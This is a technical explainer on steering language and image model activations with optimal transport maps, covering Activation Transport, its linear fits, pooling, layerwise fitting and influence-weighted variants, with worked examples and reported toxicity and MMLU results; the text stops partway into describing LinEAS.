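# Optimal transport maps for steering the activations of language and image models

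## Background: activations, steering and optimal transport

Activation steering methods change what a generative model produces by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, without retraining it. They can make a language model write less abusively, for instance, or push an image generator toward watercolours. The methods described here use optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the least total cost. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such framework, Activation Transport (AcT), which fits functions that map the activations typical of one sort of input, such as toxic text, onto those typical of another.

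### Layers, units and activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer of the model computes new lists from those the previous layer produced, and the output of the last layer gives the probabilities of the next token. Each coordinate of a layer's output list is a unit, and its value on a given input is the unit's activation. Image generators also have layers and units, but often use positions in the image instead of tokens.

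The activations for a single sentence therefore form an array of M units by L layers by K tokens. Suppose we run the model on a few hundred toxic sentences and record one unit's activation on each, averaged over the sentence's tokens. These values are a sample from the source distribution. A few hundred harmless sentences give a sample from the target distribution in the same way. The rest of this report is about how to close the gap between these two samples.

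### Why intervene while the model runs

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further. They may use instruction fine-tuning, which trains on examples of requests with good answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains toward outputs that people prefer. Rodríguez and colleagues object that further training requires more computing and memory as the number of parameters grows. They also object that training on new data alters parameters that other abilities depend on, so a model can become more polite but worse at answering questions.

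Prompting takes little effort but offers only loose control. For example, a web summary of Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* describes image generators that draw what the prompt told them to leave out. Steering is a middle option between prompting and fine-tuning. It needs a few hundred example sentences, and according to Apple most steering methods do without back-propagation, the gradient computation that makes training compute-intensive. However, steering requires the ability to read and overwrite the model's internal values, which customers of a closed chat service don't have.

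### Steering by the difference of means

The commonest steering method is also about the simplest. Take the mean activation over the target examples, subtract the mean over the source examples, and add the result to the activations at run time:

v = (mean target activation) − (mean source activation)

a → a + αv

Here a is the list of activations at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a strength that the user picks. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls this difference of means the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. The method is motivated by the linear representation hypothesis. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that many researchers suspect features such as sentiment or refusal occupy a low-dimensional structure among the activations, perhaps a single direction.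 If a feature does lie along a single direction, moving the activations along it should strengthen or weaken that feature.

Versions differ mostly in where the examples come from and where the vector is added. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the main ones. Activation Addition (ActAdd) subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt and adds the difference at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) averages the difference over many such pairs. Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. It trains a linear classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then shifts only the heads where the classifier does best. The examples need not come in matched pairs. When a behaviour has no natural opposite, a common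 fallback, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the mean over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show the behaviour.

The rest of this section uses an invented example in which one unit has activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four toxic sentences, and 0, 1, 2 and 3 on four harmless ones. The means are 5 and 1.5, so the difference of means is −3.5. Adding this difference to the toxic activations, with α = 1, gives −1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. Their mean now matches the harmless mean of 1.5, but their range is still 6, compared with 3 for the harmless activations, and two of them lie outside the harmless range.

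An average discards the scatter of the individual values. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examines this scatter by projecting each activation onto the line through the two means, which shows how far the two sets of activations separate along it. Optimal transport takes the scatter into account.

### The optimal transport problem

Optimal transport goes back to a 1781 memoir by the French mathematician Gaspard Monge. As *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) recounts, Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least work. We write μ for the distribution of the sand and ν for the shape of the ditch. A transport map T sends the grain at x to T(x).

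The pushforward of a source distribution μ by a map T, written T#μ, is the distribution of T(x) when x is drawn at random from μ. The share of T#μ in any region B equals the share of μ that T moves into B. For a finite sample, taking the pushforward just means moving each point x to T(x). T must turn μ into the target distribution ν, which means T#μ = ν.

Many maps meet it. In the example one could move 2, 4, 6, 8 to 0, 1, 2, 3 in that order, or to 3, 2, 1, 0, and either way the pile ends up with the target distribution. A cost decides between them. Let c(x, y) be the price of moving a grain from x to y, for instance the squared distance (x − y)². Monge's problem, in modern form, is:

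minimise the average of c(x, T(x)) over x drawn from μ, subject to T#μ = ν.

In the example, the squared distances add up to 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 54 for the order-keeping map and 1 + 4 + 25 + 64 = 94 for the order-reversing one. Keeping moves small seems attractive for steering, because a smaller change to the activations is less likely to damage whatever else they encode.

Sometimes no map can turn the source distribution μ into the target distribution ν. In an example from Chewi and colleagues, μ has all its mass at 0, while ν has half at −1 and half at 1. A map sends 0 to only one place, so it can't put mass at both points. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by letting mass split. His version replaces the map with a coupling, a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows μ and y on its own follows ν. The goal is to find the coupling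 with the lowest average cost.

That lowest cost also supplies a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With |x − y|^p as the cost, for some p ≥ 1, the p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p(μ, ν) = (minimum over couplings of the average of |x − y|^p)^(1/p).

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is zero exactly when they are identical. Unlike several other measures, it remains informative when the distributions do not overlap, because it depends on how far the mass would have to move.

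### The exact solution for a single unit

Finding an optimal map is generally hard, but it is easy for one unit because each activation is a single number. Sorting the source and target samples gives the map, which sends the smallest source value to the smallest target value, the second smallest to the second smallest, and so on.

*Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (2026) proves in a few lines that nothing beats this. Suppose that some plan crosses: of two source values a ≤ b, it sends a to the larger target value d and b to the smaller one c. Swap the destinations. With squared distance the swap saves

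(a − d)² + (b − c)² − (a − c)² − (b − d)² = 2(b − a)(d − c),

which is never negative. In the example, sending 2 to 1 and 4 to 0 costs 17, and uncrossing them brings the cost down to 13. Repeat until no crossings remain, and what is left is the sorted pairing. The same argument works for any convex function of the difference x − y.

To turn the pairing into a formula that also covers values absent from the sample, one needs two functions. The cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the share of a distribution at or below x. The quantile function Q(r) runs the other way and gives the smallest value at which that share reaches r, so that Q(0.5) is the median. The optimal map is

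T = Q_target ∘ F_source, that is, T(a) = Q_target(F_source(a)).

If a fraction p of the source values lie at or below a, then T(a) is the target value at the same fraction p. In the example, half of the source values lie at or below 4, and the target reaches one half at 1, so T(4) = 1.

| Toxic activation | After adding the difference of means | After matching ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
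| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3 |

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, states that the formula requires a source with no atoms, meaning that no single value has positive probability. The formula would fail for a unit that outputs exactly zero on half of its inputs, because a map cannot split the probability at zero between different target values, just as it cannot send one point to two. Two samples of equal size don't need this condition, because the map can be found by sorting both samples and matching them in order. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) notes that the map is the same for every submodular cost, a class that includes squared distance.

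Photographers may know the procedure as histogram equalisation. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes how it ranks the pixels of two greyscale pictures by brightness and gives each pixel in the first the brightness of the equally ranked pixel in the second, so that the first picture acquires exactly the second's distribution of greys. AcT does something similar to activations, fitting a separate map for every unit and ignoring how units vary together. This simplification reduces the computation needed to estimate the maps, and later methods try to remove it by transporting whole vectors.

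### Gaussian activations, and when a shift is enough

If the source and target are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the rank-matching map is a straight line. A value's rank within a Gaussian depends only on how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. Matching ranks thus amounts to keeping that number fixed. With source mean m_a and standard deviation σ_a, and target mean m_b and standard deviation σ_b, the map is

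T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a).

*Transport away your problems* (2021), which uses optimal transport to calibrate computer simulations, gives the same formula, which subtracts the old mean, rescales, and adds the new mean. In the running example, the target's standard deviation is half the source's, so T(a) = 1.5 + 0.5(a − 5), which maps 2, 4, 6, 8 to 0, 1, 2, 3. This agrees exactly with rank matching only because both invented samples are evenly spaced. A straight-line map cannot turn a distribution with one peak into a distribution with two.

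Now let the spreads be equal. The ratio σ_b/σ_a is 1, and the map reduces to

T(a) = a + (m_b − m_a),

which is steering by the difference of means at full strength. For Gaussian activations, then, the usual steering vector is the optimal transport map of each unit, provided that the behaviour in question changes the unit's average and leaves its spread alone.

### The case against a constant shift

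Rodríguez and colleagues argue that this proviso does not hold in practice. They plotted the standard deviations of activations in Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, on toxic and non-toxic sentences, and found that they differed. Adding a constant cannot correct this difference, because it moves every value by the same amount and does not change the shape of the distribution. Some activations will then land outside the range that the model normally produces, as −1.5 and 4.5 did above, and later layers will receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Since generative models are known to be brittle, Rodríguez and colleagues expect this to weaken the steering and harm the model's general performance. They argue that most earlier steering methods are versions of a shift and so have the same problem.

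The steps of this argument are not equally secure. Unequal spreads are a measurement, and that a shift preserves them is arithmetic. The claim that the leftover mismatch does noticeable harm is a conjecture about how models behave, and the size of the mismatch bears on it. *Computational Optimal Transport* shows that the squared 2-Wasserstein distance splits cleanly into two parts:

W₂² = (difference of means)² + W₂² between the two distributions after centring both at zero.

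A constant shift removes the first part, the difference in means, and leaves the second, the difference in shapes, unchanged. In the running example, the means account for 12.25 of the total squared distance of 13.5 and the shapes for 1.25, so the shift removes about nine tenths of the total. Where a behaviour moves a unit's mean a long way compared with its spread, rescaling may make little detectable difference to the output. No per-unit map can guarantee a realistic combination of values, since every unit may be within its own normal range while the combination is one that the model never produces.

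Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the rescaling matters. Comparing two forms of AcT gives a fairly direct test. Mean-AcT only shifts each unit's activation, while Linear-AcT shifts and rescales it. If the argument is right, Linear-AcT should steer better, or do less damage for the same amount of steering.

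## Collecting activations and fitting the map of one unit

Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT both use the same recorded activations of a model on a set of source texts and a set of target texts. They differ only in the straight line they fit to these activations. To make a model write about football, for example, Rodríguez and colleagues used 700 sentences on other subjects as the source and 700 that mention football as the target.

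A program runs the model on every sentence and records the activations of the units to be steered. For each unit, it then pools the activations from each sentence into one number, sorts the source and target numbers separately, and fits a line that maps the sorted source values to the sorted target values. Only the line's two parameters need to be stored. *LinEAS* (Rodriguez, Klein et al., 2025), which introduces a successor to Linear-AcT, comes with code that has the same broad stages of extracting activations, learning an intervention and evaluating the steered model. The code's demonstration uses 20 sentences.

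Sorting pairs the toxic and harmless activations by rank, so no toxic sentence needs a harmless counterpart. Each unit is sorted separately, so the same toxic sentence may be paired with different harmless sentences in different units. The fit therefore doesn't record which activations occurred together in the same sentence.

### Pooling the tokens of a sentence

In Gemma2-2B, AcT worked best at 52 normalisation layers of 2,304 units each, so a 30-token sentence produces about 3.6 million numbers. Pooling reduces this to about 120,000. Rodríguez and colleagues compared four ways of pooling on this model. For each, they fitted Linear-AcT, applied it at full strength, and measured the share of the model's continuations that a classifier labelled toxic. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

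| Pooling | Toxic continuations (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 53.06 |
| Minimum | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 45.85 ± 0.09 |
| Maximum | 1.80 ± 0.12 | 47.01 ± 0.30 |
| Last token | 0.47 ± 0.17 | 48.49 ± 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 51.87 ± 0.06 |

Keeping only the last token reduced toxicity the most but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.6 points. Averaging over tokens lowered it by 1.2 points and was chosen as the better compromise. The difference between the two toxicity scores is small relative to the variation between runs, but the 3.4-point difference in MMLU accuracy is far larger than that variation. The comparison covers one model and one task.

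Averaging over tokens complicates comparisons with earlier methods, most of which record only the last token. If AcT does better than one of them, some of the advantage may come from the averaging rather than from transport.

### A least-squares line through sorted activations

The exact rank-matching map would require a cumulative distribution function and a quantile function for every unit. Rodríguez and colleagues considered this too costly. They also wanted a simple map because transport maps are hard to estimate from few samples, and because AcT stacks one layer's maps on top of another's. They therefore allow only maps of the form

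T(a) = ωa + β.

Let a(1) ≤ … ≤ a(n) be the sorted source activations of a unit and b(1) ≤ … ≤ b(n) the sorted target activations, with means m_a and m_b. Linear-AcT chooses ω and β to minimise

S = Σ (b(i) − ωa(i) − β)².

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line sends the source mean to the target mean. Now write ã(i) = a(i) − m_a and b̃(i) = b(i) − m_b for the centred values. Substituting for β leaves S = Σ (b̃(i) − ωã(i))², and setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives

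ω = Σ ã(i)b̃(i) / Σ ã(i)².

This is ordinary linear regression of the sorted target values on the sorted source values. Fixing ω at 1 in the same calculation gives Mean-AcT, since the best β is then m_b − m_a.

An increasing line preserves the order of the values it moves, so matching by rank still minimizes the sum of squared differences between the moved source values and the target values. S/n is therefore the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values after the move, and Linear-AcT is the increasing line that minimizes it.

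If a unit has source activations A = 1, 2, 3, 6 and target activations B = 2, 3, 5, 6, the means are 3 and 4, and the centred values are −2, −1, 0, 3 and −2, −1, 1, 2. The products of the paired centred values add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 6 = 11, and the squares of the centred source values add up to 14, so ω = 11/14 ≈ 0.786 and β = 4 − 0.786 × 3 ≈ 1.643. The table compares this line with a pure shift, with the Gaussian map (which matches the mean and standard deviation) and with exact rank matching.

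| Source activation | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT | Gaussian map | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.43 | 2.31 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.21 | 3.15 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6 |
| Remaining squared distance | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0 |

The squared distance before any move is 1.5. Mean-AcT reduces it by two thirds but maps the value 6 to 7, one unit above the target sample's maximum. Linear-AcT maps 6 to 6.36, which is only 0.36 above that maximum.

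Preprint versions from 2024 by Rodríguez and colleagues misprint the denominator of ω as the sum of squared centred target values, Σ b̃(i)². The resulting ω does not minimise the sum of squares that they define just above it. The version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has Σ ã(i)², as derived here. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, likewise compute the slope as the covariance of the paired values divided by the variance of the source. In the example, the misprinted formula gives ω = 11/10, which sends 6 to 7.3 and widens the spread of the activations when matching the target requires narrowing it.

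### How the fitted line differs from the Gaussian map

Let σ_a and σ_b be the standard deviations of the two samples and r the correlation between their sorted values. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for ω by n turns it into a covariance over a variance, and therefore

ω = r(σ_b/σ_a).

The Gaussian map has slope σ_b/σ_a, so the two maps agree only when r = 1. This happens when the sorted target values, plotted against the sorted source values, lie on a straight line, meaning the two samples differ only in position and width. In the example, r = 11/√140 ≈ 0.93. Linear-AcT multiplies the source's standard deviation by ω, so its outputs have standard deviation rσ_b, about 7% less than the target's. The Gaussian map matches the target's standard deviation exactly but leaves a slightly larger distance to the target.

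The same quantities show how much rescaling can gain. Mean-AcT leaves a squared distance of σ_a² + σ_b² − 2rσ_aσ_b and Linear-AcT leaves σ_b²(1 − r²). The difference between them is

(σ_a − rσ_b)².

When the two spreads are nearly equal and r is close to 1, this is close to zero and the two methods do almost the same thing.

### Leaving unfamiliar values alone

A few hundred sentences provide little information about the extremes of a distribution, so a line fitted to their activations may be inaccurate there. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore restrict the map to a transport support, normally the range from the smallest to the largest source activation, [min A, max A]. AcT leaves activations outside the support unchanged. In the example, the support is [1, 6], so an activation of 0 stays at 0, whereas the unrestricted line would have moved it to 1.64.

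They tested supports of different widths on Gemma2-2B, for both Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT. They started with the 40th to 60th percentile of the source activations, widened the support in steps to the full observed range, and then removed the limits. For each setting they measured toxicity and also perplexity on Wikipedia sentences, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limits raised perplexity further.

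AcT uses these limits by default when removing a behaviour and drops them when inducing one. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that the limits matter most when the source distribution is narrower than the target, which they take to be typical of removal. Toxic sentences, for example, are specialised and vary much less than the harmless target text. A steered model also processes and generates plenty of harmless text, whose activations may fall outside the toxic range and need no correction. A narrow source and a broad target also tend to give ω above 1, so the line pushes distant values even further from the mean. For induction, the source is general text, whose observed range is already broad, and the user wants to move nearly all activations.

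This reasoning is sensible, but the published test of the support covers only toxicity removal, so it does not show that dropping the limits is better for induction.

The limits also make the map discontinuous. In the example, an activation of 6 moves to 6.36 while one of 6.1 stays at 6.1, which reverses their order. Optimal transport for a single unit never reverses order, so the optimality argument no longer applies once the limits are added as a safeguard.

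### From sentence averages to single tokens

AcT fits its maps to averages over whole sentences but applies them to the activations of single tokens. This is because Rodríguez and colleagues designed the maps so that they can be merged into the preceding layer. If that layer computes γa + δ, changing its parameters makes it compute ωγa + ωδ + β at full strength. The layer treats every token alike, so the merged map must too. The same issue arises in image models, where AcT by default averages over the positions in an image. Rodríguez and colleagues also fitted their image version of ITI-C (inference-time intervention with a classifier) to such averages, then applied it at every position separately.

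Single tokens vary more than sentence averages. For sentences of equal length, the variance of single-token activations is the variance between the sentence averages plus the average variance within a sentence, and the fit uses only the variance between averages. The harm this does depends on the form of the map. For a straight line without limits,

average of (ωa + β) over the tokens = ω × (average of a) + β.

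Moving each token separately therefore moves the sentence average exactly as intended. Suppose a source sentence has three tokens with activations 0, 1 and 8, which average 3. The line from the example moves them to 1.64, 2.43 and 7.93, which average 4, the value the line assigns to 3. A curved map would not generally have this property. The argument also fails for minimum, maximum or last-token pooling, because a map fitted to those values will usually affect the average token differently. This may partly explain why averaging preserved so much more MMLU accuracy.

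Averaging still leaves a problem, because Linear-AcT learns ω from differences between sentences but uses it to multiply the differences between tokens of the same sentence. Toxic and harmless text may not differ in the same proportion within sentences as between them. Mean-AcT avoids this problem because a shift leaves the differences between tokens unchanged.

The transport support causes the other problem. Sentence averages span a narrower range than tokens do, so checking each token against that range can exclude many of them. With the support [1, 6], the tokens 0 and 8 would stay unchanged and only the 1 would move, which would raise the sentence average from 3 to 3.48, less than half of the intended change. A map with limits is also no longer a straight line, so the user can't merge it into the preceding layer. The claim that AcT adds no computation at run time applies only to maps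 without limits and with a fixed strength. Otherwise each unit needs an extra multiplication and addition, and perhaps a range check, which is still little work compared with running the model.

### Earlier methods as straight lines

Rodríguez and colleagues argue that many earlier steering methods are special cases of the map ωa + β. Most of them fix ω at 1 and differ in how they obtain β. Representation Engineering (RePE), for instance, computes β for each input from a pair of prompts. Det-zero and AurA also change ω. Det-zero replaces the activations of units that detect a concept well with a constant, and AurA shrinks the activations of units that distinguish toxic from harmless sentences.

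| Method | ω | β | Where it acts | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | 0 | m_b | Units that detect the concept | Maximum |
| AurA | 1 − Gini | 0 | Units that respond more to toxic text | Maximum |
| ActAdd | 1 | Difference between two prompts | A layer found by search | Last token |
| CAA | 1 | m_b − m_a | A layer found by search | Last token |
| RePE | 1 | Difference that depends on the input | A layer found by search | Last token |
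| ITI-C | 1 | Direction from a classifier | Attention heads found by search | Last token |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | m_b − m_a | Any layer | Mean |
| Linear-AcT | r(σ_b/σ_a) | m_b − ωm_a | Any layer | Mean |

The Gini coefficient in AurA measures how well a unit separates the two kinds of sentence. It equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the unit more than a random harmless one. If the separation is perfect, ω = 0 and AurA sets the unit's activations to zero, while a unit with p at or below one half keeps its activations. If the values in the example were AurA's recordings, p would be about 0.34, because the source activations are mostly the lower ones, and AurA would leave the unit unchanged. Det-zero, if it picked this unit, would set every activation to 4.

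Some of these methods have a real connection with transport. CAA uses the shift that minimises S when ω is 1. ActAdd does the same with only one source prompt and one target prompt, so its shift can be far off. In a simulation with Gaussian samples of equal spread, Rodríguez and colleagues found that every method they compared except ActAdd gave the same map.

For other methods, the formula describes little more than the form of the intervention. Any method that adds a vector fits it with ω = 1, regardless of where the vector comes from. ITI-C takes its direction from a classifier that uses many units at once, so each unit's β depends on the others and does not minimise a transport cost. Det-zero and AurA are not designed to reproduce the spread of the target.

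The formula also omits which layers, units or tokens to change and how to pool the recordings, though these choices can matter as much as the map. It fits RePE poorly, because β varies with the input and the method therefore has no single map. It does not cover methods that rotate the activations or project them onto a few directions, because they mix the values of different units.

AcT uses the strength parameter λ to move activations that fraction of the way along the map, while earlier methods multiply β by λ. The two are equivalent when ω = 1.

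### Do the transported activations match the target?

Rodríguez and colleagues plotted the activations of one unit from each of five layers of Gemma2-2B, comparing toxic sentences before and after steering with non-toxic sentences. Under Linear-AcT, the steered distributions overlapped well with the non-toxic ones. Under ITI-C, at the strength that had worked best against toxicity, the overlap was often poor, and the activations of some units moved far while those of others barely moved.

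They did not choose the units at random. In each layer they picked the one with the highest value of

(average squared error left by the map) / (|m_b − m_a| + σ_a + σ_b),

in order to show units whose source and target distributions differ. This choice is in one respect hard on Linear-AcT, since a high score means that the map left a large error. But the score depends on the method, so four of the five layers show different units for Linear-AcT and ITI-C. Only in layer 7 do the plots show the same unit under both, with a score of 0.234 for Linear-AcT and 0.289 for ITI-C. Squaring the error in the numerator but not the spreads in the denominator also favours units with large activations. Five units chosen in this way illustrate what rescaling can do but say little about the typical unit. Good overlap is in any case what the least-squares fit aims at, and the plots do not test whether it improves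 the text.

A straight line fails more seriously when the target has several peaks. Suppose the source activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the target activations are 0, 0, 10 and 10. Linear-AcT gives ω = 4 and β = −5, which moves the source to −1, 3, 7 and 11. The values 3 and 7 fall between the two peaks, where the target has no activations. The correlation of the sorted values is still 0.89, so a high r does not rule this out. If the source and target were exchanged, the line would move the activations to 1.5 and 3.5, both within the new target's range, which seems less dangerous. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the activations of current models mostly have a single peak, and they leave other cases outside the scope of AcT. Clustered transport later addressed the problem by moving different groups of activations differently.

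### Giving some examples more weight

AcT weights every sentence in a sample equally. Dixon and colleagues object that some examples express a concept only weakly and all contain unrelated content, so a map may capture particular words instead of the concept. They propose weighting examples by influence, an estimate of how much the model would change in some respect if it had trained slightly more on a given example.

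To define the respect that matters, they write prompts with two possible completions each, one that contains the concept and one that does not. A prompt about something tall seen through a window might continue with a giraffe or with a cloud. They measure how much more probable the model finds the completion with the concept, averaging the log-probabilities over tokens so that long completions do not dominate. The gradient of this measure with respect to the model's parameters gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to favour the concept. After scaling the gradient of each prompt to the same length, they average them into a single direction q. The influence of an example z is then

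I(z) = −qᵀ(G + δI)⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's loss on z, G approximates the curvature of the loss, δ is a small positive number that makes the inversion possible, and the I inside the bracket is the identity matrix. Training on z would move the parameters along −∇L(z), so the score is high when that movement points towards the concept. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which small changes would disturb the model's other predictions.

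The score splits into one part per layer. Dixon and colleagues standardise these parts and convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. A temperature controls how unequal the weights are, from equal weights on all examples to all the weight on one example.

Sorting still gives the pairing, but an example with a large weight may now pair with several others. The sorted source values can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a quarter of it, and the sorted target values on the same line with lengths equal to their weights. The overlap between two segments is the share of weight that passes between them. If the targets 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the example have weights 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the source value 1 divides its quarter equally between 2 and 3, the source value 2 goes to 5, and the source values 3 and 6 both go to the target 6. The weighted target mean rises from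 4 to 4.875, and the least-squares slope falls from 0.786 to 0.571. The fitted line now sends the value 1 to 3.73 instead of 2.43.

Dixon and colleagues weight the target examples when they induce a concept and the source examples when they suppress one. IF-Act is their name for the weighted form of Linear-AcT. They also applied the weights to LinEAS, which trains the lines of all layers together, and tested both versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives their results for suppressing toxicity, with a language model judging the continuations.

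| Method | Gemma: toxic (%) | Gemma: MMLU (%) | Llama: toxic (%) | Llama: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.4 | 55.0 | 26.8 | 56.2 |
| AcT | 8.3 | 52.4 | 25.7 | 51.7 |
| IF-Act | 3.1 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 27.6 |
| LinEAS | 9.5 | 52.0 | 10.1 | 55.4 |
| IF-LinEAS | 1.8 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 55.4 |

For the lines fitted in closed form, weighting lowered toxicity but also reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to 27.6%, little better than guessing among four answers. The results were worse for inducing everyday concepts such as clouds and balloons. On Gemma, the share of texts that contained the concept rose only from 70.8% to 72.1%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 91 to about 1,010. On Llama, the share fell from 25.1% to 2.9%, below that of the unsteered model. IF-Act did better at making models prefer true answers. It raised one accuracy measure on Gemma from 24.5% to 27.8% with 32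 fitting examples, but the advantage disappeared with 1,024.

The slope formula suggests why strong weighting may do damage. As the weights concentrate on a single target example, the target's spread and ω both shrink to zero, until the map sends every activation to the same value, much as Det-zero does. When the source examples are weighted instead, σ_a shrinks, so ω can become very large. Dixon and colleagues did not test this explanation.

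IF-LinEAS did better, roughly halving the toxicity rate on Llama and cutting it by four fifths on Gemma, with no further loss on MMLU. Weighting by influence can therefore help, at least when the method fits the layers together. But it requires gradients and an estimate of curvature, so it loses some of the simplicity that made AcT attractive. Dixon and colleagues also ranked the examples by a measure that takes less compute, how far their activations lie along the difference between the two kinds of completion. This gave a noticeably different order (rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.50 in two comparisons), which shows that influence captures something else. It doesn't show that influence steers better, and they leave the comparison with other ways of weighting to future work.

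## Fitting maps across layers, one after another or all together

On Gemma2-2B, AcT steers units in 52 layers that feed into one another. A line fitted to a unit in the tenth of these layers suits the activations that layer produces in the unsteered model. Once the first nine are steered, the tenth receives different inputs, so its activations shift before its own map acts on them, and the fitted line may no longer suit them.

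In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so an early change persists. If the maps in the early layers have already made a later layer's activations for toxic text resemble those for harmless text, that layer's map will move them a second time.

An invented example shows the size of the error. One unit in the first layer has activations 2 and 6 on two source sentences, and 0 and 2 on two target sentences. A unit in the second layer takes the first unit's activation as input and outputs it unchanged, or outputs zero if it is negative. Each map can only add a constant to a unit's activations. Without steering, both units have the same activations, so fitting each map separately gives both a shift of −3, which moves the source mean of 4 to the target mean of 1.

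When both maps are on, the first map moves the source activations to −1 and 3, the second layer turns these into 0 and 3, and the second map moves them to −3 and 0. The average squared distance from the target values 0 and 2 is then 6.5, compared with 0.5 without the second map.

### Fitting one layer at a time

Rodríguez and colleagues deal with this problem by fitting the layers in order, which they call causal estimation. Sequential fitting, as it is called here, works as follows:

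1. Run the sentences through the untouched model and record the first layer's activations.
2. Fit a line for every unit in that layer.
3. Run the sentences again with the first layer's maps switched on, and record the second layer's activations.
4. Fit the second layer's lines to these changed activations.
5. Continue to the last layer, always with the maps of all earlier layers switched on.

Rodríguez and colleagues use this procedure for both Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT, and they note that Representation Engineering does something similar. Their formal definition simplifies the procedure by applying each layer directly to the recorded activations. But those recordings are averages over sentences, while a layer takes every token as input, and a layer's average input doesn't generally determine its average output. A program must therefore rerun the sentences or store the activations of every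 token.

In the example, the second layer's source activations are 0 and 3 after the first map is applied. Their mean is 1.5 and the target mean is 1, so the second map shifts them by only −0.5, to −0.5 and 2.5. Their squared distance from the target is then 0.25.

### Which activations should serve as the target?

That calculation took the second layer's target from the untouched model. Definition 3.2 of the AcT paper instead sends the target samples through the maps as well. The first map would then move the target activations 0 and 2 to −3 and −1, and the second layer would turn both into 0. The second shift would become −1.5, moving the source to −1.5 and 1.5. The squared distance between these values and the activations that the target sentences produce without the maps is 1.25, five times as large as before.

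For some layers the rule in Definition 3.2 undoes the benefit of sequential fitting altogether. Suppose a layer computes f(x) = Wx + c, where W is a matrix that may mix the units, and suppose the previous map shifts every activation by v. The difference between the target and source means after the layer is

[W(m_b + v) + c] − [W(m_a + v) + c] = W(m_b − m_a).

The shift v cancels out, so the next map is exactly the one that a separate fit on the untouched model would have produced, and the source overshoots just as far. The same is true of Linear-AcT if the layer only rescales and shifts each unit separately, because applying the same linear function to both samples leaves the relation between them unchanged.

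Layers of real models are not linear, and the limits on the transport support leave some target activations unchanged. Both make sequential maps differ from separate ones even under Definition 3.2, but it is hard to predict by how much or whether the difference helps. The definition is also defensible, since a steered model applies the maps to harmless text too. The fit would then close the gap between toxic and harmless text as the steered model processes them. But the activations for both kinds of text could drift together away from any that the later layers received in training.

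LinEAS avoids this drift by keeping its target fixed. According to the documentation of its code, by Rodriguez and colleagues, the program computes the target activations before it trains any maps. The targets are therefore the unmodified model's activations on the target sentences.

### Does the order of fitting matter in practice?

Rodríguez and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential fitting of AcT on Gemma2-2B, steering the normalisation layers that follow each attention and feed-forward block. Without steering, 4.17% of the model's continuations were toxic. Fitting the maps simultaneously on the untouched model reduced this to 0.65%, and fitting them sequentially reduced it to 0.56%.

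Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that sequential fitting steers more effectively, but the evidence is weak because the gap is only 0.09 percentage points. In the pooling comparison on the same model and task, Linear-AcT has a spread of 0.10 points, and its mean of 0.70% is further from the sequential result of 0.56% than the simultaneous result is. The argument for taking earlier maps into account is sound, but this experiment does not show that doing so reduces toxicity.

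We would also expect a small gap if the program followed Definition 3.2 literally, since the two procedures would then often fit similar maps. Comparing sequential fitting under fixed targets and under moving targets would settle the question.

### One loss for all layers

Sequential fitting takes account of the maps at earlier layers but not of each map's effect on later layers. Rodriguez and colleagues raise this objection in the LinEAS paper and argue that locally tuned maps cause unintended shifts when the model runs on text outside the fitting sample. LinEAS, short for linear end-to-end activation steering, trains all the maps together.

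It places a map T after each chosen layer f, so that an input x passes through

x → f₁ → T₁ → f₂ → T₂ → … → f_L → T_L.

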